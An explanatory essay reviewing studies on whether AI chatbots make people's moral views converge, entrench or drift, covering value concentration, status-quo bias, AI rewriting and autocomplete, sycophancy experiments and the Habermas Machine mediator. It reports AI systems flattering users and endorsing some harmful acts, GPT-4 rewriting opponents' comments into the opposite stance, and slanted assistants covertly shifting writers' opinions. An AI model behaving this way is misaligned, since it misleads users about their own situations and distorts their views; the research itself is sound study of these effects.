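The dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent declined to pay for a brother's graduate degree despite being able to afford it. Each dilemma has an average of about 32 human judgments. The researchers had ten language models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared how often each model found the behaviour acceptable with how often people did.

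When at least 90% of people agreed, the models usually gave the same verdict. When people split almost evenly, the GPT models' split differed from the human split by an average of 34 percentage points. For a case that divided people 50–50, that would mean the model split 84–16. Two users who asked the model about that case would get the same verdict about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if each asked a stranger on the forum.

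The researchers also sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models mostly cited values that are also common among people, but cited them much more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity, communication and child welfare more often than the models did.

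These percentages make the gap look larger than it is for any one dilemma. The researchers scored the variety of values within each dilemma from 0 (every explanation cites the same value) to 1 (all values appear equally often), and people averaged 0.57 while models averaged 0.46. The comparison is also between many people and a single model that answered many times. One friend's moral vocabulary is probably narrow too, but people have different friends, while many of them may consult the same model.

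When the researchers told the models which values people tend to cite on each topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64% and the variety of values rose by 13%. But few people seeking personal advice are likely to include that information in their prompts.

### Different languages, similar morals

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tests whether a chatbot gives different moral answers when asked in different languages. The questions came from two international surveys that ask people in many countries how far acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the languages the surveys had used, asking each question ten times per language and averaging the answers.

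The model's answers varied a good deal by language but didn't reproduce the differences between countries found in surveys. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while the gaps between countries within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

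The pattern also depended on the topic. On bribery, fare-dodging and tax cheating, the model's answers were almost always condemning in every language, and stricter than the public's in most countries. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did. So even one model's answers don't reflect a single moral outlook across all topics.

Some of the convergence follows from the method. Vicario and colleagues gave the model a language but not a country, so any two countries surveyed only in the same language automatically got the same answers from the model. This is partly realistic, since a chatbot may have no information about whether a question in English comes from Lagos or London. But the study doesn't show how the model would advise someone who described her family and community.

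Telling a model whose views to express doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews research in which models given an identity produced an outsider's stereotype of it. When asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one model began by mentioning that it might not be able to see the details of the border.

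### A shared preference for leaving things alone

Models also seem to share some biases in moral judgment. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study by Cheung and colleagues in which language models endorsed doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. The models also leaned toward answering "no", whichever option that meant choosing.

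Chatbots show a similar leaning in advice about policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports on a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one prompt, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the prompt described the pause as existing policy and asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

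The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Six chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it was already in place but only 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot explained 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. This is good evidence of a shared tendency, at least for policy, because the two versions of each dilemma differed only in what was already in place. The researchers found no clear tendency of this kind in advice about recipes or home heating.

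But a tendency that all chatbots share doesn't necessarily make people's views more alike. Suppose one country allows assisted dying and its neighbor bans it. Chatbots that favor the status quo would advise citizens of each country to keep their current law. Views might converge within each country, but the two countries would disagree as much as before.

Developers can also move a model away from the common outlook on purpose. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) mentions political censorship in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and right-leaning and antisemitic answers from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The shared leanings therefore result from how most developers currently train their models, and they could change.

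### What happens to a moral argument when AI rewrites it

Shahid and colleagues mainly studied how AI affects people's own arguments, in experiments with 465 people in India and the United States. Some participants read hostile online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam and wrote a comment in reply. GPT-4 then rewrote the comments to be "constructive", which the researchers told it meant respectful, fact-based, balanced and likely to promote understanding.

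The researchers labeled the values in 336 pairs of comments using a standard list of ten basic values. In this list, benevolence means concern for other people's welfare, universalism means concern for equality and social justice, and security means concern for social order and stability. The table shows the main values as percentages of all the values in the comments.

| Value | All comments, original | All comments, rewritten | Opponents of same-sex marriage, original | Opponents of same-sex marriage, rewritten |
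|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 9.4 |
| Security | 18.2 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 3.1 |
| Conformity | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Benevolence | 12.1 | 21.2 | 8.0 | 22.7 |
| Universalism | 29.6 | 42.7 | 16.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-4's rewriting weakened the three conservative values in the comments and strengthened the other two. It also made the Indian and American comments more alike. Universalism made up 27.1% of the values in the Indian comments and 32.4% in the American ones before rewriting, and 43.7% and 41.7% after. The gap shrank from 5.3 points to 2, with the Indian comments now having the higher share.

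The rewriting often changed the writer's position as well. When it changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it also made the stance more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 the writer's stance. One Indian participant wrote that marriage is meant for having children and that India should not legalize gay marriage. GPT-4 rewrote the comment as an argument against that opinion, on the grounds that many heterosexual couples have no children and that legalization wouldn't necessarily affect India's culture.

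The instructions probably explain part of this. A request to promote understanding and avoid conflict is close to a request for benevolence, and some conservative arguments are hard to phrase in a way that everyone will find respectful. Most of the writers also never saw the new version of their comment, so the experiment shows what GPT-4 did to their arguments and not what they would have posted. (In 102 of the 336 pairs, the writers chose their own instructions and could ask for another version until they were satisfied.)

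The researchers showed 180 other people pairs of comments, one human version and one AI version, and asked which better matched their values. Each reader saw comments by people from their own country who shared their stance. American supporters of same-sex marriage chose the AI version 68% of the time, while American opponents chose the human version 57% of the time. The people whose arguments a writing assistant like this changes most may therefore stop using it, which would limit how much it could make public debate more uniform.

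### Uniform style, same content

Ordinary polishing seems to change much less. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of research papers, all from before ChatGPT, and asked three older models to rephrase them, correct their grammar or improve them in similar ways. They then compared how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts.

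Where the reduction was statistically significant, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 21% to 50%, which means the standard deviation fell by about 11% to 29%. But when the model Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23%. The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 on a computer-generated measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

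The study also looked for the same trend in real-world writing, which makes up most of its 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity became less varied in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts. In the stories and abstracts, the amount of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later declines in variety. The evidence that AI caused the trend is weaker here than in the rewriting experiment, because other things changed over the same years, and abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT.

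A text's style carries information about the writer's morals. Sourati and colleagues trained software to infer people's moral values, as measured by questionnaires, from texts they had written, then tested it on versions that AI had rewritten. Its average score fell from 0.640 on the originals to 0.578 on the rewrites, while random guessing would score 0.521. By this measure, the rewriting removed about half of what the software could detect about a writer's morals. Rewriting politicians' texts also made the software more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats.

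None of these writers had changed their minds, because the researchers did the rewriting without them. A population's writing can therefore become more uniform, and even appear to lean toward one party, while its beliefs stay as diverse as they were.

The finding that content survives rewriting may not hold for moral arguments. The rewriting experiment used fiction and research abstracts, which rarely take a side on a moral controversy. An automatic similarity score may also miss a reversal of position, since comments for and against same-sex marriage share most of their subject matter. The 91% figure from the experiment in India and the United States came from people who read the comments.

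### Do people correct what AI writes for them?

Writers could prevent these changes by editing the AI's text, but they mostly don't. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal, a list of their reasons or their own paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

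People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it.

The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate both kinds of paragraph without knowing which was which. With AI, writers came across as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points). The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated or guessed, such as clarity, anger and education. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, largely because AI made hesitant writers sound sure of themselves.

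This is almost the opposite of what happened to the comments on same-sex marriage and Islam, where GPT-4 moved opponents toward the other side when asked to be constructive. The models in the British experiment strengthened the stance they received. How AI writing tools change an argument therefore depends a lot on what someone asks them to do with it, and they don't pull all opinions toward one point.

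Readers may still misjudge what other people think. If AI softens half the objections to a policy, the policy will seem to have fewer opponents than it does, and if AI hardens everyone's arguments, the public will seem more divided than it is. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the AI had introduced more distortion. People could then change their own views because they have misjudged public opinion.

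### Do writers come to believe what they wrote?

Writing with AI can also change the writer's own opinion. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others one set up to argue that it is bad. The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

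Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. The opinions of people who got these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without help, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost.

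Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less. So the effect comes partly from writing alongside the suggestions, not only from learning new arguments.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The first two are plainly moral questions. People who received slanted suggestions moved toward the AI's position, while those who wrote alone didn't move. Most people who saw the suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the slant before or after they wrote didn't reduce its effect.

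Several explanations are possible. Suppose a man who mildly supports the death penalty accepts a suggested sentence about innocent people on death row. He might adjust his opinion to fit what he has written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. He might read his own essay and conclude that he must be against executions. Or wrongful convictions might just be on his mind when he takes the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a change in how people write that could contribute to any of these. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their own memory for ideas and instead judged and built on the ones the AI offered.

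How long the effect would last depends on which explanation is right. A consideration that is just on someone's mind will probably fade within hours, but a change in what he thinks he stands for might last longer. The experiments measured attitudes only in the short term and weren't designed to separate these explanations.

In the testing experiment, opinions shifted even among the people, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggestions. Comparing this group with everyone who wrote alone isn't a fair test, because its members chose to reject the suggestions. But we would expect people who reject arguments for testing to favor it less than average, so the shift is more surprising. It suggests that merely reading the suggestions while writing may be enough to change opinions.

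### A shift in beliefs is not yet convergence

These experiments show that AI can move writers' beliefs, but not that it makes those beliefs more alike. An average shift of nearly half a point could mean that writers' views drew closer together, as with the hypothetical Chatbot A, or that everyone moved by about the same amount, as with Chatbot B. In the experiment with rule-based and outcome-based chatbots, each chatbot moved its users' views a long way but did not reduce the spread of the scores it raised.

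Researchers had also deliberately given the writing assistants a slant. An ordinary assistant would probably lean less strongly, and on some topics its suggestions might follow the direction the writer had already taken. Separate experiments are needed to measure how much conversations with ordinary assistants widen or narrow the range of opinion.

The most direct evidence that users are converging would come from a panel survey, which asks the same people the same moral questions year after year. Researchers could compare how the spread of answers changes among people who start using chatbots heavily and people who don't. The experiments on rewriting and autocomplete can't replace this, because they lasted minutes and studied one topic at a time. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani say the field also lacks studies that follow people's reasoning over time.

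Even a panel survey could mislead, because heavy users differ from other people in age, education and politics, and people can converge because they watch the same news. People also increasingly use language models to answer open-ended survey questions about their own beliefs, according to the same review. Their answers could grow more alike because the same few models wrote them. Multiple-choice questions would reduce this problem, though they reveal less about people's reasons.

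So far, there is good evidence that models share some leanings and that AI makes writing more uniform, but weaker evidence that beliefs converge as a result. Similar prose is a poor guide to belief, because people can adopt a chatbot's phrasing for clarity and keep their opinions. But the autocomplete experiments changed people's opinions partly through what they wrote, so someone who uses a slanted assistant every day may eventually come to believe what it helps her write.

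### What would be lost if people thought alike?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that convergence would harm a society's ability to reason even if it helped each person. They cite experiments in which people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more similar to one another's. They also cite research in which groups of people who approached problems differently did better than groups of the most able individuals. They worry that models trained on text shaped by earlier models could narrow the range of ideas further.

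The argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose five siblings estimate how many hours of care their father needs each week, and the true answer is 6. They guess 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their average guess is 5, so as a group they are off by only 1 hour, although individually they are off by an average of 1.8. People's mistakes partly cancel out, and a simple formula describes by how much:

- Squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

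Here the individual squared errors are 16, 4, 1, 0 and 4, which average 5. The variance is 4, so the group's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1. Suppose all five siblings then ask a chatbot and accept its estimate of 4.5 hours. Each is now off by 1.5 hours, which is better than their previous average. But the variance is zero, so their errors no longer cancel out, and their joint estimate is off by 1.5 hours instead of 1.

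This depends on people making different mistakes. If all five had assumed that their father could still cook for himself, their guesses would all have been too low, and a chatbot that corrected the assumption would have improved both the individual guesses and the group's. Many of the worst moral errors in history were shared by most people in a society, so diverse views within that society would not have cancelled them out. It is also unclear what the "true answer" would be to a question such as which sibling should provide the care.

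Diversity can also make it more likely that someone will raise a moral consideration everyone else has overlooked. If five relatives discuss whether a couple should divorce, one of them will probably bring up the children. Language models mention child welfare less often than people do and autonomy much more often, so if each relative had consulted a chatbot first, all five might make the same point about personal freedom.

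Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that diversity has drawbacks, since people who reason very differently find it harder to communicate and coordinate. How much a society would lose from less diversity also depends on whether chatbots replace other advisers or add to them. In the surveys by Zheng and colleagues, people who asked chatbots for moral advice more often also tended to ask other people more often. For these users, even a chatbot with a narrow outlook is only one of several sources of advice.

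## Do chatbots that agree with their users push views apart?

Even if chatbots share a narrow moral outlook, people's views won't converge on it if the chatbots tell each user that she is right. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy. Suppose Anna moved her father into a care home without consulting her sister Ruth, and the two no longer speak. Each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot, which agrees with her. The sisters still disagree as much as before, but each is now surer of her view and less likely to apologize.

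Sycophancy could also widen disagreements. In the earlier example, five people rated how right it is to report a colleague who pads expense claims, giving ratings of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If a chatbot moved everyone except the person at 5 one point further in the direction they already leaned, the ratings would become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The mean would still be 5, but the standard deviation would rise from 2 to about 2.8.

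### Why training makes chatbots agreeable

Developers adjust chatbots toward the answers that human raters prefer, often using a second model, called a preference model, that predicts how much people will like an answer. If people rate an answer a little higher when it takes their side, the chatbot learns to take their side whether or not they are right. People also tend to rate an answer soon after reading it, before they find out whether following it lost them a friend.

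*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of freely available models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Ratings may not be the only cause, because the further training also includes imitating example conversations, and earlier researchers found some sycophancy in models without the further training.

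### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models sided with people who described something they had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where strangers judge people's behaviour, all of which had ended with a verdict against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. (The article's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be an average of such gaps in percentage points.)

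These rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which seem to have been the majority on two of the three question sets. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%. But the typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,400 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or criticized them. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings on seven-point scales were when the AI took their side.

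| Experiment | How right they felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. One reason may be that the supportive replies mentioned the other person and her point of view less often.

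In the imagined conflicts, people who felt more in the right had moved further from the Reddit community's verdict, so by that standard their views got worse. The real conflicts are harder to judge because nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right.

The experiments also had neither a neutral chatbot nor a group that received no advice, so part of each gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their supportive chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do, so the live experiment fairly tests what would happen if those chatbots criticized their users instead. It doesn't show that talking with a commercial chatbot makes people more self-righteous than they would have been on their own.

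### Political attitudes and everyday choices

Flattery can also make political views more extreme. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. People preferred these chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that challenged them were highly biased.

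The chatbots changed people's attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, and people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. Removing the compliments but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less polarizing.

These results come from chatbots that the researchers had made unusually agreeable or disagreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions the *Financial Times* data editor's view that AI tends to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment, which would bring their views closer together.

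Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary chatbots directly. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The last column shows the gap between the two sides' average final choices, in standard deviations.

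| Condition | Chatbot's arguments that favored the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | n/a | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The most likely reason is that 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and people have usually thought less about the arguments against their view. The more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer of these opposing arguments and had no significant effect on the gap. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices apart.

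This is some of the best evidence on default conversations, because nobody had told the ordinary chatbot what to promote and a comparison group had no conversation. The effect did not differ significantly for moral decisions. It shrank from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations when the researchers replaced three yes-or-no choices with ratings of how sure people were. They also measured the gap between two groups, which can narrow while the spread across the whole population grows.

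Some of the narrowing was probably improvement, since people who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. But unlike someone quarrelling with a sister, participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier and had little pride at stake in how they divided $3. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

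People can also become more certain of their decisions while those decisions become more alike. In this experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people more certain, and the more sycophantic one made them even more certain, although it seems to have reduced their errors less than the ordinary one did.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can happen even if the chatbot says nothing false. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising sequence" and a participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as an example, it is correct, but it fits her wrong guess equally well, so she learns nothing and feels confirmed. An ordinary GPT chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and its users became slightly more confident.

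### Moral verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations described earlier, estimates how often users hand moral judgments to a chatbot. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were in the most severe category, in which users systematically relied on Claude for moral judgment, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance". The researchers analyzed 7,883 conversations of at least moderate severity, in which, for example, the user regularly asked Claude what was right or wrong. If those were all such conversations in the sample, they made up about one in 190.

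About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. *Who's in Charge?* found that users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answers. The verdicts were most often about other people in the users' lives.

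In these conversations, deference and sycophancy can be hard to tell apart. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative supplies all the evidence, so the chatbot's answer may largely repeat her own account with an outsider's authority. Her partner could get the opposite answer from the same chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. But it was above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false. Users can therefore give high ratings during a conversation to advice they would later regret. These ratings don't prove that users prefer such advice, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated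 a different answer.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would favor answers of this kind. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, for example by asking Claude to settle a moral question for the user, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. It picked such answers about as often as random selection would have, so in this test the training signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

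### Do newer models flatter less?

There is no good evidence that chatbots that agree with their users push views apart. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency has increased slightly since 2024, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), reports on a Stanford study which found that nearly half of the documented weaknesses in language models faded, on average within 16 months of first being described, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

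User feedback on Claude is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude changed, because users became more willing to discuss personal problems, or because different people started leaving ratings.

Users may not want much more flattery than they already get. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the other experiments, in which people preferred sycophancy to criticism or disagreement. Together, the results suggest that companies have little to gain from making chatbots more agreeable but could lose users by making them more critical. No published study seems to have used newer models to repeat the experiments on personal conflicts.

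### Is entrenchment a kind of drift?

Entrenchment needn't count as a fourth outcome alongside improvement, homogenization and drift, because becoming surer of a view is itself a change that can affect what someone does. Anna might call Ruth to apologize if she is 60% sure of her view of the care home, but she probably won't if she becomes 95% sure.

If confidence counts as part of a moral view, entrenchment is usually a kind of drift. Anna's added confidence is drift if the chatbot would have made her just as sure of the opposite view had she started with it. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favored the user's leaning, so the support people got depended partly on what they already thought. If a chatbot gives Anna good evidence, and would have given her the same evidence whichever way she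 leaned, her added confidence is an improvement.

Entrenchment should still have its own name because researchers can easily miss it. If they record only people's ratings, they may find no change even though everyone has become harder to persuade. This resistance could keep people's views from improving later, since Anna may now dismiss a good point from Ruth that she would have considered a week ago.

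### When support helps

Some people are right but unsure of themselves. A man whose manager mocks him for refusing to falsify a safety record may need to hear that he is doing the right thing. A chatbot that supports him makes him more likely to act on a sound judgment, while one that carefully sets out both sides might weaken his resolve. *Who's in Charge?* likewise accepts that deferring to an adviser isn't always harmful, and that the harm depends on whether people end up with false beliefs or act against their own values.

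But support is only good evidence that someone is right if the adviser would have withheld it had he been wrong. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that she treated Ruth fairly. Her chatbot supports 90% of people who acted well (an invented figure) and 51% of people who acted badly (the rate on the Reddit posts). If it supports her, the chance that she was fair is:

- (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.51) ≈ 0.64

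Support from a candid friend who backs 90% of people who acted well but only 10% of those who acted badly would raise Anna's confidence that she acted well to 0.90. She should therefore gain much less confidence from the chatbot's support than from the friend's. She may not realize this, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

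Flattery can also undermine a sound judgment that someone holds without much confidence. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot that answers "You did what's right for you". If the user did do something wrong, the chatbot has talked her out of a correct judgment.

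## What happens to views when AI mediates a group discussion?

An AI mediator reads the opinions of everyone in a group and writes statements they might all endorse. By contrast, a chatbot gets only one side at a time when two people separately describe their quarrel to it. Because developers design AI mediators to bring people together, studying them is a good way to test whether views can improve as they converge.

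The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, using questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatize the National Health Service.

### A simulated election

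Groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on each question and never talk to one another. Each member first writes a private paragraph explaining their opinion. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group from these paragraphs. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner.

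Suppose there are only three candidate statements about the voting age, and the smaller model predicts these rankings:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 |
| One | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 | Lower it to 16 |

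Only one member puts "local elections only" first, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to each of the alternatives. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, always picks a statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, so it tends to favor compromises. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

The system repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, the members choose between the winning original and the top-ranked revision.

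To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were amateurs who received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human statements were shorter than the AI's (105 words on average, compared with 126), but people still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

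That comparison had no critique round. In groups that did have one, members chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred the revision just because they had put more work into it. But in a further experiment where everyone wrote critiques, people preferred statements that incorporated the critiques to statements that didn't.

### How far did views converge?

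People can endorse a compromise without changing their minds, so the researchers also asked participants before and after each session how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60.

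Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in three sets of groups. Since one person switching sides can change a group's score by 40 points, an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one more person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. After 60% of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's.

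This measure records which side people are on, not how far apart they are. Suppose three members "somewhat agree" with a position and two "somewhat disagree". If everyone moves two steps toward agreement on the seven-step scale, the group's score rises from 20 to 100, but its members are as far apart as before. Some of the observed rise could therefore be a shift rather than homogenization. But at least some people did move toward one another. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more the other members' initial views influenced their final ratings.

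Another 372 people wrote opinions and then read and rated one another's, without a mediator. Their agreement did not change (−0.5 points), so reading others' opinions apparently wasn't enough to bring people's views closer together. But unlike the mediated participants, they didn't write critiques, and that extra round of thinking may explain part of the difference.

The human-mediator experiment offers some evidence against this explanation. It had no critique round, yet an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. A good compromise may therefore bring people's views closer whether a human or an AI writes it. The evidence is limited because members had also read an AI statement in those rounds.

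### Did the AI push people?

A mediator could produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers used software that places a text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in those revised after the critiques, more than its share of the group.

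However, people's views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further toward it. Perhaps the majority tended to have better arguments, or people were uncomfortable being outnumbered.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups:

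| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit didn't change. Groups became more united on average across the nine questions, but the assembly ended almost evenly split on asylum.

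A politically biased AI might have moved many groups in the same direction, so Tessler and colleagues checked whether members were more likely to move toward a position when more of the AI's statements favored it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts.
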